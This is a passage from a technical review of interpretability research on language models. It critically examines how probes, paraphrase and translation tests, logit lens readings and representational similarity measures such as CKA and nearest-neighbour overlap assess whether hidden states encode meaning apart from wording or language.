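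Both the token and the meaning were harder to recover in the middle layers of the model. Triplets failed most often in the layers where tokens were hardest to read, which contradicts the idea that the decline reflects a shift from words to meaning. Performance on MTEB, a collection of benchmarks for text embeddings, also stagnated or dropped in these layers for most types of task, including classification and retrieval.

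A gain in meaning is only one possible cause of a drop in probe accuracy. Adding enough random noise to a state would also lower accuracy, but it would destroy the meaning too. Or the model may store the token in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog" at odd positions, and the reverse at even positions. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the word, but no linear probe can, even if it also receives a coordinate that indicates whether the position is odd or even. Something like this must be happening, since the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built can still recover the prompt. It goes through the positions in order and tries vocabulary items until one reproduces the observed state.

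The probe itself can be a limitation. For a state of 3,000 numbers, $W$ has nine million entries, and the researchers typically used 3,000 sequences of 50 tokens, or 150,000 tokens. They also weakly penalised $W$ for departing from the identity matrix. Part of the decline might therefore occur because states have moved far from the input vectors, and a probe with more data might still read them.

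Li and Subramani mention two more explanations for their result. There are far more base forms than grammatical categories, and rare words account for most of the errors. The probes also did nearly as well when each word form had a random label, so their selectivity was close to zero in every layer. This would be expected if the probes recognised each word form and memorised its label. Their high accuracy in early layers is then not evidence that the model groups "walk" with "walked".

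### Separating meaning from wording by geometry

Triplet tests compare whole states, so they can fail even if one part of the state tracks meaning perfectly. The method of Dasgupta and colleagues (May 2026) looks for such a part by finding directions in which a state moves a lot when the meaning changes and little when only the wording does.

Their dataset has 1,400 groups of sentences, each built around an anchor such as "What is the official language of France?". Each group contains 20 paraphrases ("Which language holds official status in France?"), ten "soft" changes that keep the topic ("What is the national currency of France?") and ten "hard" changes that drop it ("What is the longest river in South America?"). They use half of each group to find the directions and, as a control, test them on the other half.

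In the main test, they replaced either the invariant part or the remaining "nuisance" part of an anchor's last-token state with the same part from another sentence. They measured how far the model's next-token probabilities shifted, using KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, and the other eight models behaved similarly:

| Part replaced | From a paraphrase | From a changed meaning |
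|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| Nuisance | 0.138 | 0.114 |

The invariant part is selective. Replacing it with one from a sentence with a different meaning changed the output nine times as much as replacing it with one from a paraphrase, and using one from a different group changed the output even more (0.986). The nuisance part is not selective, and the researchers acknowledge that it probably retains some meaning. When the source was a paraphrase, replacing the nuisance part changed the output more than three times as much as replacing the invariant part.

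The replacements differ in size, which weakens these results. The method picks directions along which paraphrases differ little, so swapping in a paraphrase's invariant part usually changes the state very little, and a small change tends to have a small effect whatever it represents. Rescaling all replacements to the same length would remove this difference. The paper also reports soft and hard changes together. Any state that records the topic can distinguish a question about France from one about South American rivers, so only the soft changes test for more than that. The researchers labelled every sentence by type, so they could report the two separately.

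The method also keeps too many directions by default. It finds them using ten meaning-changing sentences from each group, and ten displacements span at most ten dimensions, so at most ten directions can have any measured sensitivity to meaning. The default is 32, which makes at least 22 of them arbitrary. This is consistent with the nearly identical results for ten and 32 directions.

This also casts doubt on the comparison with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions in which states vary most. The researchers took the difference between the average states of two groups and measured how much of it lay outside the chosen directions. This share was about 1% or less for their method and roughly 30–70% for PCA with the same number of directions. But if PCA used the same 21 sentences (the anchor, ten paraphrases and ten changed versions), 32 directions would cover every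 difference among those sentences, including all the meaningful directions the new method could find. PCA could then hardly miss half of a difference that the new method captures almost completely, so the reported gap is hard to explain unless PCA used other data.

The researchers claim only a local result, with a separate set of directions for each anchor. They do not show that a model has one set of directions for meaning that works for every sentence. The evidence so far suggests that, near a given question, some directions respond more to its meaning than to its wording.

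### Paraphrases are rarely exact synonyms

All of these tests depend on sentences that are supposed to mean the same thing. Dumpala and colleagues define this strictly, requiring each sentence to follow from the other. Older datasets are looser. MRPC accepts some pairs that give different information about the same topic, and QQP accepts questions that have the same answer, though it can take outside knowledge to recognise that they do.

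Even carefully prepared paraphrases can differ slightly in meaning. Someone can be "originally from" a town without being "native to" it. Dasgupta and colleagues pair "Describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats" with "Detail how house cats pursue and capture prey", but the second prompt leaves out when and where cats hunt. Language models write many of these paraphrases. Dumpala and colleagues found subtle changes of meaning in theirs, and two experts corrected them. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), people judged whether about 1,250 pairs of questions "ask the exact same thing", with 92–98% agreement. That study kept only paraphrases with a word overlap below 0.8, which still allows much shared wording.

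A small nonzero distance between two paraphrases may therefore be correct, even for exact equivalents such as "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is shorter than Alice". The next sentence is more likely to be about Alice after the first and about Bob after the second, and a model that predicts text should represent that difference. A test that requires zero distance will count such differences as errors.

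Triplet tests are less vulnerable to imperfect paraphrases, because the paraphrase only has to be closer in meaning than the distractor. People picked the right caption about 96% of the time in SugarCrepe++, so faulty items can't explain why embedding models fail more than half of the swaps. Faulty items could explain much of the gap on replaced objects, where people scored 97% and the models 91–95%. But passing a triplet test shows only that the model places the paraphrase closer than the distractor, not how much closer. A paraphrase at distance 0.30 and a distractor at 0.31 count as much as a paraphrase at 0.05 and a distractor at 0.90.

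A more informative test would use edits that change the meaning by different amounts and check whether larger changes in meaning move the state further. Dasgupta and colleagues' edits are suitable because some preserve the meaning, some reverse it, and some fall in between. One of the in-between edits changes "I saw the man who was holding a telescope" to "I saw the man with a telescope", which could also mean that the speaker was looking through the telescope. However, they report only how much of the movement falls outside the invariant directions. If the invariant directions carry meaning, edits that introduce ambiguity should move the state further along them than edits that preserve the meaning, but less far than edits that clearly change it.

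## Translation tests and what languages still share

Translation removes most of the words that paraphrases still share. An English sentence and its Japanese translation use different scripts, and even languages with the same alphabet spell most words differently. If a model's states for the two versions are close, shared spelling is a much weaker explanation than it is for paraphrases.

Some of the text survives, however. Here is an English sentence with its Finnish translation:

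- Nokia sold 3,200 phones in Berlin in 2019.
- Nokia myi 3 200 puhelinta Berliinissä vuonna 2019.

Both versions contain "Nokia", the same digits and a full stop, and "Berlin" and "Berliinissä" may start with the same token. Related languages also have cognates, such as "water", which is spelled the same in English and Dutch. Even when the two versions share no tokens, they have the same topic and about the same length. Languages that seem distant can still share tokens. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) could not tell Japanese from Chinese tokens because the two scripts share many characters. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) applied four measures of sharing between languages to 21 models, and all four correlated with vocabulary overlap (rank correlations of about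 0.33 to 0.41).

### The usual curve

The standard test takes $N$ sentences in languages $A$ and $B$, runs each version separately, averages the hidden states over the $T$ tokens of each version, and compares the averages layer by layer:

$$\bar h_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{\ell,t}, \qquad \bar S_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos\big(\bar h^{A}_{\ell,n},\, \bar h^{B}_{\ell,n}\big)$$

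In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) compared the representations of exam questions in English and five other languages in Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B. Similarity rose sharply in the early layers, stayed level in the middle and declined at the end, which is the usual pattern. They take this to mean that early layers bring the languages into a shared semantic space, middle layers reason there, and late layers produce text in the required language.

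The procedure averages over the whole prompt, including the preamble and instructions, which are the same for every question in a language. Two unrelated questions might therefore score nearly as high as a question and its translation, and the procedure doesn't include pairs of unrelated questions to check this.

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four 24-layer models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on English and Finnish. They then compared each of 2,000 Finnish news sentences with its English translation and with 50 random English sentences. The similarity of translations rose quickly between layers 4 and 6, stayed high, and fell sharply after layer 22, and the similarity of random pairs followed the same curve.

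So the curve itself is weak evidence of shared meaning, because the representations of all sentences move into the narrow cone described earlier in the middle layers. This cone can be extremely narrow in multilingual models. Holmström and colleagues found average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random states in the layers where sharing peaked. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) found that token states lie closer together in multilingual models than at equivalent depths in monolingual ones. Only the gap in similarity between translations and random pairs can count as evidence of shared meaning.

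### An untrained model also has a gap

Leino and Tiedemann found a clear gap in all four models, but they also found one in an untrained model whose weights were still random.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every token starts from a random vector of the same length, so that the vectors of different tokens are almost perpendicular. If two sentences have $n$ and $m$ tokens, none of them repeated, and share $k$, then the cosine of their averages is about

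$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

Two translations of 20 tokens each that share a name, a year, a comma and a full stop have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, while an unrelated pair that shares only the punctuation has about 0.1. This gap appears even in a model that has learned neither language. Since each layer adds to the existing vector, the gap can persist through layers that do nothing useful. Leino and Tiedemann suspect the same effect in their cosine results, which they call "somewhat unreliable".

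A trained model's gap therefore has to exceed what shared tokens alone would produce, and the untrained model gives only a rough estimate of that amount. Training could make names count for more in the average, which would widen the gap even if the model captured nothing else about the sentence's meaning. A stricter baseline would pair each Finnish sentence with an unrelated English sentence of similar length that shares as many tokens with it as the translation does.

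### Better evidence from the same models

Leino and Tiedemann's other measurements are more convincing. One is projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which finds combinations of coordinates in the English states that rise and fall together with combinations in the Finnish ones. On 20,000 translation pairs, the score reached about 0.7 in the middle layers. It was far lower in both controls, which used shuffled pairs and the untrained model. However, PWCCA gives a full score to any two sets related by an invertible linear map, so it can show that the languages have related structure without showing that translations have similar vectors. This distinction matters for all comparisons of whole sets of representations.

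They also measured how well each neuron's activity predicts the language of a sentence. The 1,000 most predictive neurons for each language were mainly in the first and last few layers. In layers 14 and 15, nearly 60% of neurons hardly predicted either language. But the number of language-specific neurons grew during most of training, so that number is a doubtful measure of sharing.

In the last experiment, the researchers computed a vector from the hidden states of 997 translation pairs and added it to the hidden states throughout the model while it continued 200 short English stories. The continuations came out in Finnish. Another language model rated their fluency at about 3.7 out of 4, almost as high as for ordinary Finnish continuations (3.8). Their coherence with the English story was lower, between 2.2 and 2.5 on a scale where 1 means unrelated, compared with about 2.9 to 3.0 for continuations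 of a Finnish translation. Much, but not all, of the story's content evidently survives the change of language.

The models differed only in how much of their training text consisted of translation pairs: 0%, 1%, 2% or 5%. By the end of training, this made almost no difference to any measure of sharing. Translation pairs seemed to increase sharing during roughly the first fifth of training, and the models that had them ended up with slightly fewer language-specific neurons. So a model doesn't need to see sentences next to their translations to represent them similarly. However, ordinary web text may contain some translations by accident, and the experiment covered only small models and one pair of languages.

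### Switching off the gap

Translations also have more similar states than mismatched sentences in larger models. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) compared English with Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian in three models of seven or eight billion parameters. They measured the similarity between sentences' last-token states, then subtracted the average for mismatched sentences from the average for translations. The difference was largest in the middle layers and small in the earliest and latest layers.

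They then looked for neurons in the first 20 layers that move a state towards the midpoint between English and the other language. Switching off the top 1,000, only 0.2% of all neurons, sharply reduced the gap, while switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The measurements used different sentences from those that identified the neurons, which is a strength. But the researchers chose the top neurons for their effect on the state and did not match the random ones for size of effect. Switching off the chosen neurons may therefore disrupt processing in general, and a model that cannot process a sentence properly will not place it near its translation either. Neurons with equally large effects in other directions would be a better control.

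Some of the gap remained for Dutch and Italian. The researchers attribute this to those languages already being close to English in the early layers. Words shared with English could have the same effect.

Tezuka and Inoue also trained a logistic regression to tell translation pairs from mismatched ones, and its accuracy was above roughly 70% in most layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier scores each sentence separately and adds the scores, so it never compares the two. If both groups contained the same sentences in different pairings, their average states would be identical and the classifier would have nothing to learn. Its success suggests that the mismatched pairs contained different sentences from the translation pairs.

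### The semantic hub

The best-known study of this kind is *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* by Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), first released in 2024. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates meaning from sight, hearing and other sources. The researchers hypothesize that a language model likewise places inputs with similar meanings near one another, whether they are in English, Chinese or computer code. They test whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence, so the test includes the random-pair baseline.

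One study used 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs by professional translators and four models: Llama-2 and Llama-3 (trained mostly on English), Baichuan-2 (mostly on Chinese) and BLOOM (on a fairly balanced mixture). In all four models, the representations of a sentence and its translation were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

The hypothesis also needs a sensitivity control, and Wu and colleagues used a good one in another experiment. They paired English sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation that lists who sold what to whom. For 2,233 sentences with two names, they compared the correct notation with one that had the names swapped. A model that registered only the words could not tell the two notations apart, but the models represented the correct one as more similar to the sentence, except for BLOOM, which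 did little better than chance. The same control would work for translations. "Anna met Pekka" is "Anna tapasi Pekan" in Finnish, while "Pekka tapasi Annan" has almost the same tokens but means "Pekka met Anna".

### Readings that come out in English

Wu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Llama-3 as it processed 1,000 passages of Chinese. They compared the probabilities the lens gave to the next Chinese token and to its English translation. For a Chinese text meaning "This paper is so hard to", the two tokens would be the Chinese word for "write" and the English one. In the early layers, neither token was more probable than chance. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English token was more probable than the Chinese one.

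To see whether this holds for languages as a whole, they added up the lens's probabilities over the vocabulary:

$$p(z \mid h) \;\propto\; \sum_{w} p(z \mid w)\; p_{\mathrm{lens}}(w \mid h)$$

Here $p(z \mid w)$ is the probability that token $w$ belongs to language $z$, estimated from how often the token occurs in each language's text. English dominated the middle layers of the Llama models even on Chinese text. In Baichuan-2, English text passed through states that looked Chinese. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language, and its top tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. BLOOM still passed the similarity test, so a model can represent translations similarly even if its states don't resemble any particular language.

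To test whether the shared space affects the output, Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts. They took the difference between the model's middle-layer states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the states for the text. They did the same with the Spanish or Chinese equivalents of these words. The table shows how steering changed the average sentiment score compared with unsteered text.

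| Text | Intended direction | Words in the text's language | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | More negative | −0.018 | −0.004 |
| Spanish | More positive | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| Chinese | More negative | −0.026 | −0.017 |
| Chinese | More positive | −0.025 | +0.001 |

The table is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that steering across languages is consistently successful. All four changes with English words go in the intended direction, but four random changes would do so one time in 16. The observed changes are also small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.02 to 0.04.

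Their arithmetic experiment had a much larger effect, although it tested transfer from English words to digits, not between languages. When a model was about to complete "4=1+" with 3, they added the difference between its states for the English words "two" and "three". At the best strength, the models wrote the smaller number and then added the remainder, as in "4=1+2+1", in more than 90% of cases, so the English words had changed a quantity that the models used in the rest of the calculation.

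### A neutral space or an English one

These results allow two interpretations. The middle layers may represent meaning in a form that belongs to no language, or they may use the dominant training language's form, with other languages converted into it. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) describes this as an open debate. Wu and colleagues take a position between the two, in which the space is shared but the dominant language provides its "scaffolding".

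Similarity can't decide the matter. Cosine is symmetric, so a high score between English and Finnish doesn't show whether Finnish moved to English or both moved somewhere else. It also doesn't help to show that many languages are close to English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that languages with more training data are more similar to English, and took this as a sign of reasoning centred on English. A neutral space could produce the same pattern. Suppose each language misses the neutral position for a sentence by some distance, in its own perpendicular direction, and the distance is smaller for languages with more training data: 1 for English, 2 for French and 3 for Finnish. The distances between languages are then:

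- English and French: $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.2$
- English and Finnish: $\sqrt{1+9} \approx 3.2$
- French and Finnish: $\sqrt{4+9} \approx 3.6$

French and Finnish are both closer to English than to each other, and French, which has more training data than Finnish, is the closer of the two. English is the nearest neighbour of both because the model has learned it best, not because the representations in this space are English.

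The logit lens seems better suited to the question, but most of the well-trained tokens available to it may be English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the answer depends on the tool. They read the same hidden states in three ways, using exam questions in ten languages other than English. The plain logit lens gave English a lot of probability. The tuned lens, which first learns to convert each layer's states into last-layer states, favoured the language of the question. A third method, which fits a distribution to each language's states and finds which one a new state belongs to, also favoured the language of the question.

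Each tool is biased towards the answer it gives. The tuned lens learns to predict the last layer, where the output language is already determined. The clouds come from states labelled by input language, so they pick up whatever traces of that language remain. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that they can't say which tool, if any, is right, because nobody can observe a model's "latent language" directly.

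Still, the lens probably doesn't explain all of the English signal. Llama-2 often gave high probability to English words while translating between two other languages, whereas Apertus-8B, a more multilingual model, did so much less. This difference and Baichuan-2's Chinese readings show that training data matters. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracked the signal across layers during translation from English to Norwegian Nynorsk. The probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. The study describes the middle layers as defaulting to English and other well-resourced languages in the Latin script, though some of that English could come from the source text.

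A second dominant language complicates the English interpretation. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined a model that answers questions about sound clips. Although the clips and prompts were in English, the top word in the middle layers was English 52.6% of the time and Chinese 38.5%. For one music clip, the word for "music" appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. This is easier to explain if the model stores a concept that lies between all these words than if it works in English. Properly distinguishing the two interpretations requires changing the concept and the language separately, as activation patching between languages does.

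### Removing the language first

Researchers don't expect the whole hidden state to be the same in two languages, since it has to encode which language the model is processing. Some therefore remove the part that identifies the language before they compare states, most simply by subtracting each language's average state.

Suppose two English sentences have the states (5, 1) and (5, −1), and their Finnish translations have (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). The first coordinate records the language and the second the meaning. Each sentence has a cosine similarity of −0.92 with its translation and 0.92 with the unrelated sentence in its own language. After subtracting each language's average state, (5, 0) for English and (−5, 0) for Finnish, each sentence has the same state as its translation.

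Other methods also equalise the variances, or remove a few directions in which the languages differ. In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) use LEACE, which changes the states as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can tell the languages apart. They fitted it to 2,560 sentences in each of 12 languages and tested it on different sentences. In a scatter plot of states from Llama-3.1-8B, the languages form separate clusters before LEACE is applied and mix afterwards.

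The procedure is designed to mix the languages, so the mixing is not evidence that the model has a shared space. If the two Finnish states in the example above were swapped, so that the first sentence's translation was (−5, −1) and the second's was (−5, 1), the languages would still overlap perfectly after the averages were subtracted, but every sentence would coincide with the wrong translation. Yamamoto and colleagues found that after the removal, translations are more similar to each other than different sentences in the same language are. The removal doesn't guarantee this, so the result is informative, although shared names and numbers could contribute to it. Running the same procedure on an untrained model would show how much.

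The procedure removed at most eleven of the 4,096 directions in this model, because twelve average states can differ along no more than eleven. Six languages that the researchers left out of the fitting still formed clusters afterwards, so the procedure had found only part of what identifies a language. It also can't detect information that only a non-linear classifier could read.

Researchers can even remove language information by accident. One measure that Holmström and colleagues examined reduces the states to the directions that hold 98% of the variance, then calculates the percentage of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. A high percentage is taken as a sign of extensive sharing. Qwen3-8B scored 90%, mostly because the reduction had removed the information that identifies the language. In the layer where the measure peaked, only two directions remained.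 Linear probes could not identify the language from those two, but they identified it with 96–99% accuracy from the discarded directions. With ten languages, if the distributions were indistinguishable, a token's own language would fit best only a tenth of the time, which also gives a score of 90%.

### Which languages, and whose translations

A translation test supports claims only about the languages and sentences it includes. Tezuka and Inoue found that the representations of Japanese and Korean did not fully merge with those of the other languages, even in the middle layers. The ten languages that Holmström and colleagues used are fairly well represented in training data, and they warn that their conclusions may not extend to rarer ones. The type of text also matters, because news contains many names, dates and figures, so its translations share more tokens than those of a conversation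 would.

Translations can cause errors in both directions. Finnish has one pronoun, "hän", for "he" and "she", so the correct translation of "She took the book" omits the person's gender. A model that represents both sentences accurately should give them different states. Human translators also reorder clauses, explain references that foreign readers might miss, and leave things out. These changes lower a pair's similarity even when the model is not at fault.

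Machine translation can lower scores on these tests through errors, such as translating "bank" as a riverbank when the sentence is about money. It can also make the test too easy, because a literal translation that keeps the original word order, leaves names unchanged and uses borrowed words instead of native ones preserves more of the surface than a good human translation would. Researchers could estimate this effect by comparing results on literal and human translations of the same sentences.

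## Comparing whole sets of representations

Comparing a sentence with its translation by cosine similarity works only if the model stores shared information along the same directions in both languages. A model could instead arrange its Finnish sentences in the same pattern as its English ones, but along different directions. Researchers can detect this shared pattern by comparing relations among many inputs, for example by checking whether English sentences that are close together have Finnish translations that are also close together. This method also works for two models whose states have different numbers of coordinates.

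Suppose a state had only two coordinates, and four English sentences had the states (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first coordinate is positive for sentences about animals and negative for sentences about the weather. The second separates statements from their negations. Suppose also that the Finnish translations had the same states rotated by 90 degrees: (−1, 3), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (1, −3). Every sentence would then have a cosine similarity of 0 with its translation, but the distance between any two Finnish sentences would equal the distance between their English counterparts.

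### Four measures

Each measure starts from $n$ inputs in two versions, such as sentences and their translations. The matrix $X$ holds the states for one version and $Y$ holds those for the other. Row $i$ of each matrix corresponds to input $i$.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Researchers calculate a dissimilarity $D_{ij}$, such as one minus the cosine, for every pair of rows in $X$, and do the same in $Y$. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

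$$\mathrm{RSA} = \rho_S\big(\{D^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products. Researchers subtract the average row from each matrix, then build the tables $K^X = XX^\top$ and $K^Y = YY^\top$, which contain the inner product of every row with every row, including itself. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^X_{ij} K^Y_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K^X_{ij})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K^Y_{ij})^2}}$$

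Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) is the average share of a sentence's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both sets. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the neighbours of sentence $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Information imbalance uses only the single nearest neighbour. Let $j(i)$ be the sentence closest to $i$ in $X$, and let $r^Y_{i,j(i)}$ be its rank when the other sentences are sorted by their distance from $i$ in $Y$. Then

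$$\Delta(X\to Y) = \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r^Y_{i,j(i)}$$

A lower imbalance means the sets are more similar. With 1,000 sentences, an imbalance of 0.1 means that a sentence's nearest neighbour in one set ranks about 50th in the other on average. Every nearest neighbour could rank near 50th, or 90% could match exactly while the other 10% are random.

Information imbalance is also the only one of the four that depends on direction. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the parabola $y = x^2$, where $x$ determines $y$, but if $y$ is 4, $x$ could be 2 or −2.

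In the four-sentence example, all the measures give their best possible score, because rotating the whole set doesn't change their scores. RSA with correlation distance is a slight exception, since it subtracts the average of each state's coordinates, which a rotation can change. Multiplying every state by the same positive number doesn't change any of the scores either. A constant shift, such as a fixed difference between all Finnish and all English states, also doesn't affect CKA.

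Uneven stretching does affect CKA and nearest neighbours. If the coordinate for negation were ten times as large in Finnish, CKA would fall from 1 to 0.20 and every sentence would have a different nearest neighbour. PWCCA, which Leino and Tiedemann used to compare English and Finnish, would still be 1 because invertible linear maps don't change it.

### High scores from unrelated data

Two unrelated sets of states can have a high CKA, such as 0.8. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA's null baseline grows with the number of coordinates relative to the number of inputs.

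The simplest case is independent Gaussian data. Take $n$ states whose $d$ coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and a second set drawn without any reference to the first. In each table of inner products, the $n$ diagonal entries are about $d$, because each compares a state with itself. The roughly $n^2$ other entries average 0, and their squares average $d$. The sum of squares is therefore about $nd^2 + n^2d$. When one multiplies the two tables entry by entry, the off-diagonal products cancel on average and the diagonal ones don't, so

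$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.80. In so many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so both tables record mostly that each input resembles itself, which is true of any data. The other measures do much better:

| Measure | Same arrangement | No relation (1,000 inputs, 4,096 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|
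| RSA | 1 | about 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | about 0.80 |
| mKNN with ten neighbours | 1 | about 0.01 |
| Information imbalance | about 0 | about 1 |

The baseline for mKNN is exactly $k/(n-1)$, regardless of how many coordinates the states have. Comparing each input with itself inflates CKA, but RSA leaves out these comparisons.

A real relation barely raises an inflated score. Suppose the relation is substantial, with a CKA of 0.25 given unlimited data. For 1,000 inputs, the same calculation gives $(d + 0.25n)/(d+n)$, or 0.85, compared with 0.80 for no relation. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the states get wider, whatever its true value.

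Real hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, so their effective number of dimensions is much smaller than $d$. If that number were 50, the baseline with 1,000 inputs would be about 0.05. The formula therefore serves as a warning, but researchers can't use it to correct results from a language model and have to measure the baseline on their own data. Using more inputs also helps, since with 100,000 inputs the baseline would be only 0.04 even if the coordinates were fully independent.

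### The best of a thousand comparisons

When researchers compare two models, they usually don't know which layers correspond, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs. If the scores for unrelated models were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be a little over three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still favours deeper models. When Gröger and colleagues ran simulations with random data, the best CKA score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

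A translation test within one model can have the same problem. Reporting only the best of 32 layers would add about two standard deviations under the same assumptions. This is partly why the whole curve across layers is more informative than its peak.

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling the rows of $Y$, so that each English sentence is paired with the translation of some other sentence. They recalculate the score for a few hundred shuffles and find the threshold $\tau$ that a score must exceed to be in the top 5% of all the scores, including the real one. The calibrated score is

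$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

For example, a CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.81 becomes 0.21. This correction is nearly the same as the one Park and colleagues apply to cosines, but it subtracts a high value of the baseline instead of its average. If the reported score is the best over all layer pairs, every shuffle must go through the same selection. The researchers shuffle the rows identically across layers, take the best score from each shuffle, and compare the real maximum with these maxima. In their simulations, correcting each layer pair separately and then picking the best still left the score inflated.

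The procedure works for any similarity measure and takes little compute, because researchers can rearrange the table of inner products without recalculating it. Some formulas also correct the bias of CKA directly, and the calibrated scores closely matched those from one of these formulas in tests. But *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular corrected estimator can err in the other direction, giving arbitrarily low scores to perfectly matching representations when researchers observe only a sample of the neurons, as in brain recordings. This should matter less for language models, where researchers can read every coordinate.

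### Shared neighbours, but how near?

Gröger and colleagues used the correction to re-examine the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, models' representations converge as the models improve, even if one model learns from text and another from images. Gröger's team tested 204 pairs, each with a language model and a vision model, on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each measure, they checked how strongly the score correlated with the language model's ability.

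| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a bias-corrected formula | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN with ten neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend for CKA weakened or disappeared, while the trend for shared neighbours remained. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are near one another but not on the global arrangement. They also found no convergence on how close those neighbours are. A version of CKA that counts only very close points fell to chance level for most pairs of models.

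The increase in global similarity with model ability largely disappeared, but all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than shuffled data on both CKA and mKNN. The result therefore does not show that global similarity itself was an artefact.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that these neighbours aren't very near. Ten out of 1,024 is the closest 1%, and in such a small collection the closest picture to a car may be any other vehicle. When they added candidates, up to 15 million, the overlap between the ten nearest images and the ten nearest captions fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between two language models or two vision models was far more stable. With more cars available, the nearest image in the vision model showed a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption in the language model was about the same make. When they instead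 compared the closest 1% at each collection size, the overlap hardly changed.

In a small collection, two models can score well above chance even if they share only coarse topic information. Suppose 1,000 sentences fall into ten topics of 100 each, and both models represent only the topic, plus random noise. A sentence's ten nearest neighbours are then ten random sentences from the other 99 on its topic, so the expected overlap between the two models is 10/99, or about 0.10. That is ten times the chance level and not far below the 0.135 for images and captions. The information imbalance would also be about 0.10, because the nearest neighbour in one model would rank about 50th in the other.

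Representations of images and captions seem to share more than categories. In a test with long captions, Koepke and colleagues calculated RSA separately within each category of photograph, such as one breed of dog. The scores between images and captions were 77–85% of those between two vision models. So images and text share much of the finer arrangement within categories, but not all of it.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* compares 16 language models and recalculates RSA using only pairs of sentences that are neighbours in at least one of the two models being compared. For sentences from the web, the score was about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 within the closest 0.5%. This is compatible with the finding about neighbours, because two models can agree increasingly on which sentences are neighbours as they improve and still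 disagree on the order of distances among them.

Two unrelated models would score about −0.6 in very small neighbourhoods, rather than 0, because a pair counts if it is close in either model and can be any distance apart in the other. A score of 0.10 therefore indicates much more agreement than it appears to. The researchers also tried weights that avoid this bias by decreasing smoothly with the distances in both models, and the score still rose as they included more distant pairs. Local agreement is probably still weaker, but by less than the difference between 0.10 and 0.53 suggests.

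### Translations of novels

Acevedo and colleagues applied information imbalance to translations in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They took 1,000 to 3,000 sentence pairs from novels, each in English and one of six other languages. They dropped the last two tokens of each sentence because these were nearly always punctuation, which creates trivial similarity. They then averaged the states of the 20 tokens before them, which gave much better results than using the last token alone.

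The imbalance was lowest in the central layers for all six languages. Shuffling the pairs raised it to 1 at every layer, so the narrow cone of states that affects cosine similarity can't explain this pattern. Hungarian, the only non-Indo-European language, had the same pattern with higher imbalances. For English and Italian, larger models had lower imbalances.

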